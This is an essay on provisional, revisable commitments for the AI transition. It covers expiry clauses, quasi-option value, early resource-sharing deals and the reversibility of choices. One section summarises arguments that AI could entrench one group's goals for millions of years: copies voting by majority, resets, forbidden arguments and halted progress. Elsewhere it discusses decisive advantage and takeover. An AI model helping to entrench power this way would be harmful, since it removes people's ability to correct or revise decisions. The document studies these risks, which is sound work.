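# Provisional and revisable commitments for the AI transition

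## What a provisional commitment is and why AI raises the question

A provisional commitment is an arrangement that binds people now but that its makers have declared temporary, pending a later decision. Examples include interim constitutions, one-season fishing quotas, and tax laws with expiry dates. People use them when they have to act before they know enough to decide well, or before they can agree. Constitutional thinkers have argued about them since at least the eighteenth century. The prospect of very capable artificial intelligence has revived the subject, because governments and companies may soon have to decide who owns resources that nobody can reach today, what legal standing AI systems have, and who governs the strongest ones.

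### Align first, decide later

One influential plan for advanced AI separates a technical task from a moral one. The technical task is alignment in a narrow sense. The researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what its operators want. The operators' wishes need not be good, so a system that helps one government claim the whole asteroid belt can be perfectly aligned. This narrow definition is attractive because engineers who pursue only intent alignment do not have to solve moral philosophy before they build a safe machine.

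In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill draws a related distinction between value-alignment, corrigibility and control. Value-alignment means an AI system itself wants to do good, corrigibility means it accepts human correction, and control means it could not do harm even if it tried. MacAskill thinks value-alignment deserves more weight than it gets, but he grants that corrigibility and control lower the chance of an AI takeover and give people time to get the rest right.

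People would use that time for deferred reflection, which means leaving contested questions of value until they have more knowledge, less pressure and AI assistance. The most ambitious version is the "long reflection", which Forethought describes as a state of low existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent ruin) and low urgency, in which people are free and able to work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. This is demanding because most of those resources must stay unclaimed until the reflection ends, or there will be little left to apply its conclusions to.

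### Choices that come due first

Deferral therefore depends on whether the hard questions can be left until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) examines which problems people could leave to aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability that still follows human intentions. It concludes that they could leave some but not all, because some problems will arise and some opportunities will have passed before such help exists, and early choices can change when and how people use it.

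The urgency comes mostly from the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems doing AI research drive very fast progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the compression of years of advances into months or less. This would happen through a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research that produces better AI systems, and those better systems then take over still more. As evidence that the loop has begun to form, the paper cites figures from the AI developer Anthropic showing that AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work under no more than broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August.

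Whether such a loop accelerates or fades depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. This measures how fast effective research labour grows relative to how fast the next improvement gets harder to find. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and speeds up above 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

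It is far from certain that this condition will hold. The estimates rest on limited historical data and stylized models, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the loop. Training runs alone can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Even so, they conclude that governments have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress at such speed would outrun normal policymaking. A legislature that needs a year to pass a bill would be too late if it began drafting only once a year's worth of progress was happening every five weeks.

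Speed would be less worrying if people could correct hasty decisions afterwards. The fear is lock-in, where some feature of society becomes very hard or impossible to change for a very long time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopts a more careful definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature locks in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain after it. Global value lock-in is the special case in which powerful actors might have adopted many different values beforehand, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

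The definition of lock-in is based on probability because requiring change to be impossible would be too strict. As Forethought points out, in some of the central cases rulers could change an arrangement at any time but never will. A clause that permits revision therefore does not show that a choice is still open, and anyone drafting a temporary arrangement has to ask how likely the people with the power to revise it are to do so. There is also no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary historical influence, since nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty counts as "notable".

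### MacAskill's explicitly temporary commitments

MacAskill argues that AI systems tasked with enforcing a constitution could keep it in force indefinitely. To counter this, he proposes in *How to Make the Future Better* that any major new law or institution carry a reauthorization clause, so that it ends after a set period unless the responsible body decides to renew it. He calls these "explicitly temporary commitments". The period could be calendar time, such as 20 years, or "subjective" time, so that the law ends once computers have performed a certain amount of computation.

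The second clock, which counts computation, makes sense if progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of progress compressed into a decade. At that rate, a 20-year clause would span two centuries' worth of change, as if a law from the 1820s came up for its first review today. Counting computation would bring the deadline forward as AI systems do more of the world's thinking.

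Setting a law's deadline by computation used would also create problems. If the world's use of computation doubles every year, about half of any long-running allowance is used in the final year, so legislators could have half the allowance left but only twelve months to act. Better software gets more thinking out of the same computation, so the amount of thinking that a unit of computation represents would change over time. Somebody also has to decide whose computers count and measure their use, a job that MacAskill does not assign to anyone. A clause under which the law expires on a calendar date or when the allowance runs out, whichever comes first, would at least limit the damage if the count went wrong.

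MacAskill finds temporary terms most compelling where people currently lack the wisdom to know which decision is right. His examples are AI rights, the use of space resources and, more tentatively, the governance of any national or multilateral project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

Possible answers on AI rights range from humans owning digital beings, as they own software today, to digital beings owning themselves, earning money and voting. Because digital beings could multiply much faster than humans, equal voting rights would soon give them nearly all political power. But MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, and if they have moral status, owning them might mean mistreating them. He admits in the Forethought essay that he has no good answer. Yet he thinks some decisions will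 come soon, since corporations already have legal personality and businesses may find it useful to give AI agents similar powers, such as owning property. Ownership could become locked in without anyone planning it, because people who profit from owning AI systems may just get used to it.

Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and even within it the Sun gives off about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. An agreement on sharing these resources would have to settle whether every person gets an equal share, what future generations and digital people get, and whether some star systems are left as nature reserves. Without an agreement, MacAskill expects a rule of "seizers keepers", under which whoever arrives first keeps the resources indefinitely. A 2015 US act, cited in a note to the Forethought essay, already gave US citizens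 and companies the right to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. MacAskill considers lock-in more likely for space than for AI rights. The timetable also differs, because he expects decision-makers to notice the issue late, perhaps only a few years before large-scale settlement begins, which would leave less chance to build on growing public interest.

It is unclear who would hold a project to build AGI to its temporary terms. Its governing board would probably have the final say over what the AI system obeys. If the system gave its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others, the board might become something close to a world government. An interim charter could require the board to seek a new mandate after ten years, but by then it might be more powerful than any institution that could refuse. MacAskill's precedent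 is Intelsat, the satellite organization that began under interim agreements, but its renegotiation involved no such imbalance of power.

He presents all this as a sketch and describes the essay's ideas as not deeply vetted. He concedes in a note that the proposal "is not entirely robust", because the parties might spend a huge amount of resources jockeying for influence as the reauthorization date approaches. This objection is strongest for his own examples, such as the resources of the solar system, because the more valuable the thing to be reallocated, the more reason the parties have to spend the interim preparing to fight over it.

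### Jefferson's nineteen years

The idea that laws should lapse automatically is much older than AI. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He answered no, because the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they have a right to use it and enjoy its yield without owning it outright. On this principle, the living may use the earth during their lifetimes but may not pass their debts on to their successors.

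Jefferson turned the principle into a number by first imagining a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. Such a generation could bind itself for 34 years on its first day, but for only one year at the age of 54. Real populations renew themselves daily, so he needed a constant term, and he chose the time until more than half of the adults alive at the start have died. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and held that no nation could validly extend a debt beyond that term. He thought the same reasoning applied to constitutions and ordinary laws, which he said naturally expire after 19 years, and he called enforcing them longer "an act of force and not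 of right".

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a living majority can always repeal a law it dislikes. He answered that the power of repeal would be equivalent to an end date only if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which he thought impossible under any form of government. Representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery and private interests also obstruct the majority. He therefore considered a law with an end date "much more manageable" than one that has to be repealed. His argument holds even if one rejects his theory of generations, because an end date shifts the burden of overcoming these obstacles from the people who want to change the law to those who want to keep it.

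Madison objected that the improvements made by the dead create a debt for the living who benefit from them, according to Professor Ilan Wurman's summary of the exchange in the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*. He also thought the scheme wildly impractical, and most later commentators have agreed, according to the outline of a Coursera course on Jefferson. His point about debts also applies to modern licences and charters, because those who build something useful under temporary terms may have a fair claim on whoever rewrites those terms.

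Jefferson and MacAskill arrive at similar clauses from different premises. Jefferson argues that the dead have no authority, which applies to every law, wise or foolish. MacAskill's argument rests mainly on how little we know, which is why he stresses some subjects over others and treats 20 years as an illustration. The two arguments have different implications if people or digital minds stop dying. On Jefferson's argument, laws would then never expire, because the majority that made them would still exist. MacAskill notes this in the Forethought essay and suspects that, over long enough periods, one ought to treat later stages of the same person as if they were someone else. The argument from ignorance doesn't need that assumption, because immortal legislators can also learn that they were wrong.

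### Five parts of any provisional commitment

Very different bargains can be called "temporary", and an expiry date alone is not enough to distinguish them. Suppose, for example, that thirty states set up a common agency, which gives a company a ten-year licence to mine one metal-rich asteroid. The drafters have to settle five things.

- What is fixed for now: the company may extract up to a fifth of the metal, and it pays a tenth of its revenue into an account that a bank holds in trust.
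- What ends or reopens the arrangement: the licence expires after ten years, and the states review it early if the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's economy.
- Who may revise it: the thirty states hold the revision right, and they need a two-thirds vote to renew the licence or replace it. The company can give evidence but has no vote.
- What happens if nobody agrees: the licence lapses and the digging stops. This is the default at expiry.
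- What is preserved meanwhile: four fifths of the metal stay in the asteroid and the money stays in the account. A further clause provides that ten years of mining give the company no claim to own the rock.

Small changes to any of these can reverse the effect of the whole. For example, the licence now lapses by default, so the company needs twenty states to vote for a renewal. If the drafters kept the same expiry date and voting rule but let the licence continue by default until the states agreed on something else, its opponents would need the twenty votes, and the company could keep mining for as long as eleven states supported it.

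The early review involves a different trade-off, between setting a date and choosing an event to trigger it. A date is easy to check, but the review then takes place whether or not anything has happened. An event can track what people worry about, and Forethought suggests the 1% threshold as one possible trigger for rules on space resources. But somebody then has to measure the space economy, and the company has a reason to dispute the figure.

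If the drafters drop the limit of one fifth, the states keep their full revision right, but the metal may all be gone by year ten. A formal right can also fail while the metal is still there. Suppose the company owns the only survey data and the only ships that can reach the asteroid. The states can then vote to end the licence, but they cannot tell what the remaining metal is worth and have nobody else to send.

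## What it is worth to keep a choice open, and what it costs

In the asteroid example, the right to end the mining licence costs the thirty states money, because a company that may lose its mine after ten years will offer less for it, and invest less in it, than one that owns the asteroid outright. Whether the right is worth this cost depends on what the states will learn during the ten years and whether they can act on it. In the 1970s, economists thinking about forests worked out how to calculate what such a right is worth.

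### Quasi-option value

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and Claude Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*) pointed out the same flaw in conventional cost-benefit analysis. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. An analyst who doesn't know what a forest will be worth normally compares its average value with the value of the road. Henry proved that this shortcut leads governments to make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. A government that leaves the trees standing can still build the road in ten years, once it knows more about the forest, but if it fells them now, it can't reverse that decision in light of what it learns.

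Fisher set out the argument in two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A government first decides whether to develop a tract of wild land, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period it learns the value of θ, which stands for everything it did not know before, such as how useful the plants growing there are. Write B(1, θ) for the second-period benefit of developed land and B(0, θ) for the benefit of wild land. A government that has kept the land wild and waits for the news can pick whichever is better in the event. One that ignores the coming news can only pick the option with the better average. The quasi-option value is the difference between what the two governments can expect, where E means the average over all possible values of θ:

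QOV = E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

This is never negative, because a government that learns θ can always ignore it and choose the option that is better on average. It is zero if the same option is better whatever θ turns out to be.

The same arithmetic applies to laws and treaties. Suppose a parliament can adopt an arrangement either permanently or in a revisable form. The permanent version pays 10 now, and later it pays either 100 or −60, at even odds. The revisable version pays only 4 now, perhaps because investors hold back when the terms may change, but parliament can cancel it in the bad case and lose nothing further. Their expected totals are:

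- Permanent: 10 + ½(100) + ½(−60) = 30
- Revisable: 4 + ½(100) + ½(0) = 54

Parliament gives up 6 for certain to avoid a loss of 60 half the time. Avoiding that loss is worth 30 on average, which is the quasi-option value. Without news, the revisable version would be worth only 24, because parliament would keep the arrangement, whose later payoff averages 20. In *What's the Option?* (2013), Traeger distinguishes this value of learning from the net gain that investment theorists calculate, which also accounts for what parliament gives up for flexibility. The net gain here is 54 − 30 = 24.

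So far parliament has always managed to cancel when it wanted to. If cancellation works only with probability q, the loss of 60 comes back in the remaining cases, and the revisable version is worth:

4 + ½(100) + ½(1 − q)(−60) = 24 + 30q

This beats the permanent version's 30 only if q is greater than 0.2. Below that, cancellation works too rarely to justify the extra 6 units parliament pays at the start. The threshold rises with this extra cost. If it were 18 units, cancellation would have to work more than 60% of the time.

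The probability q is the chance that somebody notices the bad case in time and that parliament then outvotes the people who profit from it. If the chance of noticing is one in two and the chance of then winning the vote is one in three, q is about 0.17, and the permanent version is the better choice. A drafter who adds an expiry clause to a law without considering these chances may therefore make the law worse.

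### When waiting gains nothing

Parliament could also wait for the news and start the arrangement only in the good case. That would be worth 50, slightly less than the revisable version's 54. But sometimes nobody can find out whether an arrangement is good until it has run for a while. A parliament that waits then still has to decide without knowing, and waiting is worth only 20. In that case, a trial that parliament can really end is much better than a delay.

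The OECD argues in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, that people gain nothing by postponing a decision if they cannot resolve their ignorance. Waiting can also cause irreversible damage. A government that postpones climate policy avoids spending money it cannot recover, but the planet warms in the meantime. When acting and waiting both have irreversible effects, quasi-option value does not automatically favour delay.

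The argument is also strongest for all-or-nothing choices. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a choice of degree: how much people should consume of a product that may turn out to be harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if people's "prudence", roughly how strongly future risk makes them save, is more than twice their aversion to risk, which is a restrictive condition. People who expect to learn soon whether the product is harmful may reasonably carry on for now and cut back sharply if it is.

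There is some evidence that people follow the basic logic. Rauchs and Willinger's *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996) found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will take a less irreversible position today. It is harder to say how much keeping a choice open is worth in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing before learning more came to over 75% of what they would pay on average. Both cases are much smaller in scale than space resources or AI rights, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect there.

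### Deals that depend on ignorance

Information can also destroy opportunities, although the discussion so far has treated it as helping whoever has it. Nobody can buy fire insurance for a house that has already burned down, and economists call the general principle the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices* (2005), Hatchondo illustrates it with a survey of relatives of people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57% of those interviewed declined a free genetic test. One reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance. *The Two Faces of Information* models the trade-off. Public information helps people protect themselves but weakens their ability to insure one another, so under some conditions even free, accurate information makes society worse off.

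Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) uses this principle to make the strongest case against waiting. Moorhouse accepts that people will understand more after an intelligence explosion, but argues that some mutually beneficial deals are possible only while the parties do not know how things will turn out, so they have to make them early or not at all.

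His main example is a deal to divide resources. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units today, and that without a deal one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and have 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Both have logarithmic utility, which means every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble gives each side an expected utility of ½ × log₁₀(10,000) + ½ × log₁₀(1) = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to share equally, each would have 5,000.

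The deal remains attractive when the odds are quite uneven. If a side has probability p of winning, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) guaranteed units to it, and this stays below 5,000 until p reaches about 0.92. Both sides therefore prefer an even split whenever the American chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they can still find a deal that suits both, but only a lopsided one. Moorhouse measures the joint gain as the surplus, meaning what is left of the 10,000 units once each side has received the least that it would accept. His formula gives the following results:

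| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least the other side accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The surplus is expected to shrink as news comes in, even though the favourite might lose ground. Suppose the favourite has an 80% chance today, and next year's news is equally likely to move this to 65% or 95%. The surplus would rise from today's 8,409 to about 9,600 in the first case and fall to about 3,700 in the second, for an average of about 6,600. The mathematics is the same as for quasi-option value but the result is the opposite, because news raises the average value of a choice that people can still adapt to it and lowers the average value of a deal that insures people against it.

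According to Moorhouse, the favourite has more reason to delay than the weaker side, because the favourite's bargaining position improves on average, while the weaker side would be waiting for its luck to turn. But the weaker side can offer the favourite a larger share of the surplus for signing now. Since delay would destroy part of that surplus, both can be better off than if they waited.

Another kind of deal depends on how much there will be to own. Annie and Bob each expect to have 100 units if space resources go on sale to private buyers and 10 if they do not, at even odds. Annie cares about her average outcome, and Bob has logarithmic utility. Annie can in effect insure Bob by giving him 8 units in the poor case in exchange for 30 in the rich case. Her average then rises from 55 to 66 units, and the value of Bob's gamble to him rises from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to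 35.5.

The remaining kind is about which moral views turn out to be right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people come to accept a theory on which resources can do a hundred times more good. Ava cares about this and Ben does not. Each will have 50 units whether or not people accept the theory. Ben agrees to give Ava all his units if they do, in return for 6 of hers if they don't. Ben's expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040. Someone would have to judge which theory had won, and Moorhouse suggests that the parties could agree in advance on a future AI model to do this and on the wording of the question to put to it.

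### Do the assumptions hold?

The two-power example depends heavily on risk aversion. If both governments valued every unit equally, an even chance of 10,000 units would be as good as a guaranteed 5,000, and they would gain nothing from a deal. In another example, Moorhouse uses a milder form of risk aversion, where utility is the square root of resources. With that utility function, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units to each power, and both would accept an even split only if each one's chance of getting the 10,000 units was between roughly 0.30 and 0.70. A government that mainly wants its citizens to live well has good reason to be very cautious, since the first few units provide most of what that requires, while one that wants to spread its ideology to as many star systems as possible may care about every unit.

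The example also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, an even split would satisfy both governments even if each were 90% sure of its own victory, because each would accept as little as 3,981 units. With square-root utility, however, two governments that were each 75% confident would each want at least about 5,660 units, which together is more than there is to share. Hatchondo shows in a model of financial markets that differing beliefs can discourage people from sharing risk, and that better information can then help by narrowing the disagreement. This complicates the advice to sign as early as possible. Jointly measuring each side's computing power first might make a deal easier to reach, so long as the results did not reveal a clear winner.

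Enforceability is the weakest assumption. Patell and Guest, in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), point out that an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. Even a sincere government may change its leaders or aims once it has that much power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic and denies that any realistic commitment could change the incentives of states that believe their survival is at stake. Moorhouse summarised his paper in Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, and one reader objected that history is full of powerful parties who broke their deals.

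Moorhouse is unsure whether a deal of this size could hold, though more hopeful than not. He notes that the parties can accept some chance of failure if the deal is attractive enough. How much they can accept depends on where a failed deal leaves them. If a breach restarted the race at even odds, even an unreliable deal would be worth signing. But suppose a power that kept its promises had fallen behind by the time its rival broke the deal, so that its chance of winning was down to 10%. In the example with logarithmic utility, it should then sign only if it thinks the deal is at least 49% likely to hold. That threshold is much higher than the 20% that parliament needed to make cancellation worthwhile.

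Timing makes matters worse, because the surplus from a deal is largest when the two sides are level. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), that is also when fear of the rival moving first does most to keep states racing, even if they accept that a race will probably end in ruin. On the other hand, it may be impossible to gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest consider it quite uncertain whether anyone could, partly because the winner would have to be safe from nuclear retaliation. There is also less to insure against if losing the race would be much less terrible than in Moorhouse's example.

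Private people can turn to courts, but most of what they want to trade does not exist yet. If governments auction off the stars, two people can put today's money in escrow, and the winner can use it to bid. If governments instead give every citizen an equal share, those shares may be worth far more than everything people own today, and the parties would have to promise part of them in advance. Courts in most common-law countries will not enforce a transfer of income from a contract that has not yet been made. A company that pledges part of any future windfall to the public has at least chosen to bind itself, but it too is promising money it does not have.

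### Safeguards for early deals

Moorhouse takes seriously the objection that people would sign away enormous resources before they were wise enough to do so. His example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. People who sell their claims to future resources might be even worse off, because they may no longer be able to earn wealth back by working.

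One safeguard would be to admit only people who can show that they understand what they are giving up. Somebody would have to decide how strict this test should be, a problem Moorhouse compares to the disputes over consent to euthanasia and organ donation. A strict test would exclude many people who want to take part, and if mostly educated people could pass it, they might get an even larger share of the gains.

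Another safeguard is to let an impartial body void a deal later if one party badly misjudged it, given what people could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts on grounds such as duress or mistake, but poor judgement alone is rarely enough. Moorhouse would allow broader grounds and suggests that the parties could also name a future AI model to review their deal. But every insurance contract has a loser, who then has a strong reason to claim that the contract was a mistake from the start. If reviewers voided contracts too readily, nobody could rely on the insurance to pay out.

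Moorhouse considers a cap on how much anyone can stake, for example 10% of their eventual claim on future resources, to be perhaps a more robust safeguard. A cap limits the damage from a foolish deal without requiring anybody to judge wisdom. It may also sacrifice little of the benefit of a deal. He proposes the cap for individuals, but suppose the two powers in his example agreed only that the winner would hand over a tenth of its resources. Each would then have an even chance of ending up with 9,000 or about 1,000 units. With logarithmic utility, this is as good as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, compared with 100 under no deal and 5,000 under an even split. A smaller promise is also less tempting to break, although it would leave one power with nine times as much as the other.

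### Which choices favour waiting and which favour early agreement

Whether to wait depends largely on what people expect to learn. If they expect to learn which arrangement is better for everyone, they should keep the choice open. The moral status of AI systems is a good candidate for waiting, since researchers may understand much more about it in a few decades. If people expect to learn mainly who has won, they should agree while they are still uncertain, because the reason to share disappears once they know. This applies to dividing resources between rival powers and to promises about what the leading AI project may do to everyone else.

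Many decisions involve both. Over the coming decades, people will learn what the resources of other star systems are good for and who can reach them first. It makes sense to split such a decision by agreeing early on a minimum share for each side and leaving open how it may be used. Moorhouse similarly suggests that early deals could cover only ownership, not plans for use. He also considers fixed-term deals, but warns that a party that has pulled ahead by the time they expire could dictate the next deal.

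Even where waiting seems right, adopting a revisable rule now may be better than having no rule. If ownership of AI systems becomes entrenched by habit, as MacAskill fears, the probability q that a later parliament can overrule the owners will fall. A temporary rule that parliament passes before then will probably be easier to cancel than a custom that nobody chose.

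## Which choices can be reversed

Cancelling a bad arrangement does not repair what it has already done, although the previous section's arithmetic assumed that a parliament lost nothing further once it cancelled. Thirty states can vote to end a mining licence, but the vote does not put back the metal that the company has already dug up. The value of a revision right therefore depends on what it would take to undo the choice, as well as on the probability q that anyone manages to use the right.

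Consequences fall into three classes:

- They are restorable if people can later put back the thing itself. A parliament can reinstate a tax that it abolished, and a museum can return a painting.
- They are compensable if people cannot put the thing back but can give the losers something of similar value. If the painting has burned, the museum can pay its owner.
- They are final if people can do neither, for example because the losers are dead or because nobody can reach what has changed.

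Compensation is possible only if whoever bore the loss is still around to receive it and somebody can estimate the loss and is willing to pay. Most large choices have consequences of more than one class, so sorting the consequences is more useful than sorting the choices.

### Files, rights and votes

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can still withdraw the service. Washington pulled Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, as Constantin (2026) recalls in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. No government could recall a file that thousands of strangers had downloaded. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in July that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn", though he opposes a ban on US businesses using such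 models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which are cheaper and more flexible for users. Whether or not harm follows, a developer that publishes weights cannot take back access to them. A decision to withhold weights can be reversed, since the developer can publish them next year, though the public would lose a year's use.

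A developer that erases the only copy of a model cannot get it back, because a new model trained on the same data will differ from the original.

Parliament can repeal a law that gives AI systems legal rights, but it cannot easily undo the contracts they have signed or the elections they have decided. If the systems deserve those rights, repeal also wrongs them. The harm from delaying a right is easier to repair in some cases than in others. A system that should have earned wages for ten years can receive back pay, but ten years of suffering, if AI systems can suffer, cannot be undone. This favours early protection against cruelty and more patience about property and votes. MacAskill gives another reason for patience in the Forethought essay: giving AI systems too many rights too early could make people more likely to lose control of them.

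The right to vote is especially hard to take back because the new voters can vote to keep it. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the vote to a million AI systems, whose number then doubles every year. If all humans want to repeal the law and all AI systems want to keep it, the humans have a majority for about five and a half years. If repeal needs two thirds of the vote, they have enough votes for a little over four and a half years. If the systems have moral claims, creating them is also irreversible, because people can stop making more but cannot rightly delete the ones that exist.

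Resources are simpler. A state that has sold a mine must buy it back at a price the owner accepts, or seize it and pay compensation. If it leased the mine for thirty years, it gets the site back without paying when the lease ends, but without the ore the tenant has extracted. A lease is better than a sale only if the state can still evict the tenant at that point.

### Probes that nobody can call back

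That condition would be hard to meet in other star systems. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the Sun's total energy output over minutes or hours would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industry on arrival.

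Suppose such a probe travels at 99% of the speed of light to a star 100 light-years away. It arrives after about 101 years, while a radio message takes 100. If its senders change their minds more than about a year after launch, their recall order will arrive after the probe has landed, and they will wait another century to learn whether the colony obeyed. MacAskill imagines colonies that build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, but this helps only if the colonies still want to follow those instructions. He also thinks star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

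### How AI could preserve a set of goals for millions of years

Handing authority to AI systems can be reversed for as long as people can take that authority back. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove this possibility, because it would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument assumes AI systems that can do all the relevant work at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but it does not require superintelligence.

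Such an institution would first need a precise record of its goals. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask dead lawmakers about cases they did not foresee. The institution could instead store a mind, such as an AI system that has studied the goals in detail, and run it whenever a new case arises. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Comparing several copies would help protect the record from random errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks, the majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and the majority of nine about once in 80 million. Keeping copies on different continents would also protect the record from fires and earthquakes.

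The institution then needs agents to carry out its goals. Past rulers relied on soldiers and officials with aims of their own, who could desert or stage a coup. Aligned AI systems could replace them. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to align AGI, but they argue that lock-in requires only an easier version of the task, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution that can ban rival AI systems can use slow and expensive methods to test its own.

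Loyal systems might still change as they learn, because their goals may be hard to separate from everything else they know. The institution could reset them often and have them supervised by copies that had learned less. For important decisions, it could start many copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and take a majority vote. If an argument kept changing their views, the institution could forbid that argument. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

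Finally, the institution has to survive disasters and enemies. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of ending human civilization. At that rate, civilization would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years, so the argument works only if AI systems are hardier than people. They probably would be. Dust from an asteroid impact could starve people, but machines can run on nuclear power. As for human enemies, the argument assumes that the institution starts out with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and watch anyone who might build a rival.

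Finnveden and colleagues argue that all this is feasible, not that it is likely. They consider the points about storage and survival solid. They are less sure about alignment and changing goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability there, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. This doubt matters over very long periods, because an institution with a constant yearly risk of failure has at least an even chance of lasting a million years only if that risk is below about 0.7 in a million. It is hard to see how anyone could test for this in advance. The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that even a power that dominated the Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years.

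Neither doubt would reassure people who want to revise a decision within their own lifetimes. An institution with a 0.07% yearly risk of failure has an even chance of lasting a thousand years. To have the same chance of lasting a hundred million years, its yearly risk would have to be a hundred thousand times lower.

### How short-term power could become permanent

MacAskill's account of path-dependence explains how a less dominant government might reach such a position. Path-dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He thinks two kinds of change could make society settle. People might gain more control over the future by living indefinitely, by choosing the values of the AI systems and children who succeed them, or by preventing their own beliefs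 from changing. Upheavals might also become rarer because inventors run out of major discoveries, one power eliminates its rivals, or defence becomes so strong that borders stop moving.

The evidence for some of these mechanisms is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people stopped ageing. They also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The power to design successors may matter more than longer lives, since a ruler who can choose citizens' values has little need to suppress them.

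MacAskill expects short-term control to turn into long-term control through what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure the next 20, then those to secure the next 40, and so on. Ten such stages add up to 10,230 years. But if each stage has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%. To last indefinitely, the government has to keep lowering the risk at each stage as well as extending its control.

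The danger that temporary measures become permanent is particularly serious for emergency powers. During an intelligence explosion, leaders would have good reasons to adopt temporary measures such as widespread surveillance, which could help them prevent attacks with new biological weapons. The same surveillance could help them stay in office until nobody is strong enough to enforce the expiry date. Temporary arrangements can also last for ordinary political reasons, even if no leader plans to hold on to power.

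### Moving a choice into a better class

Drafters can often get most of what they want from a choice in a form that is easier to undo.

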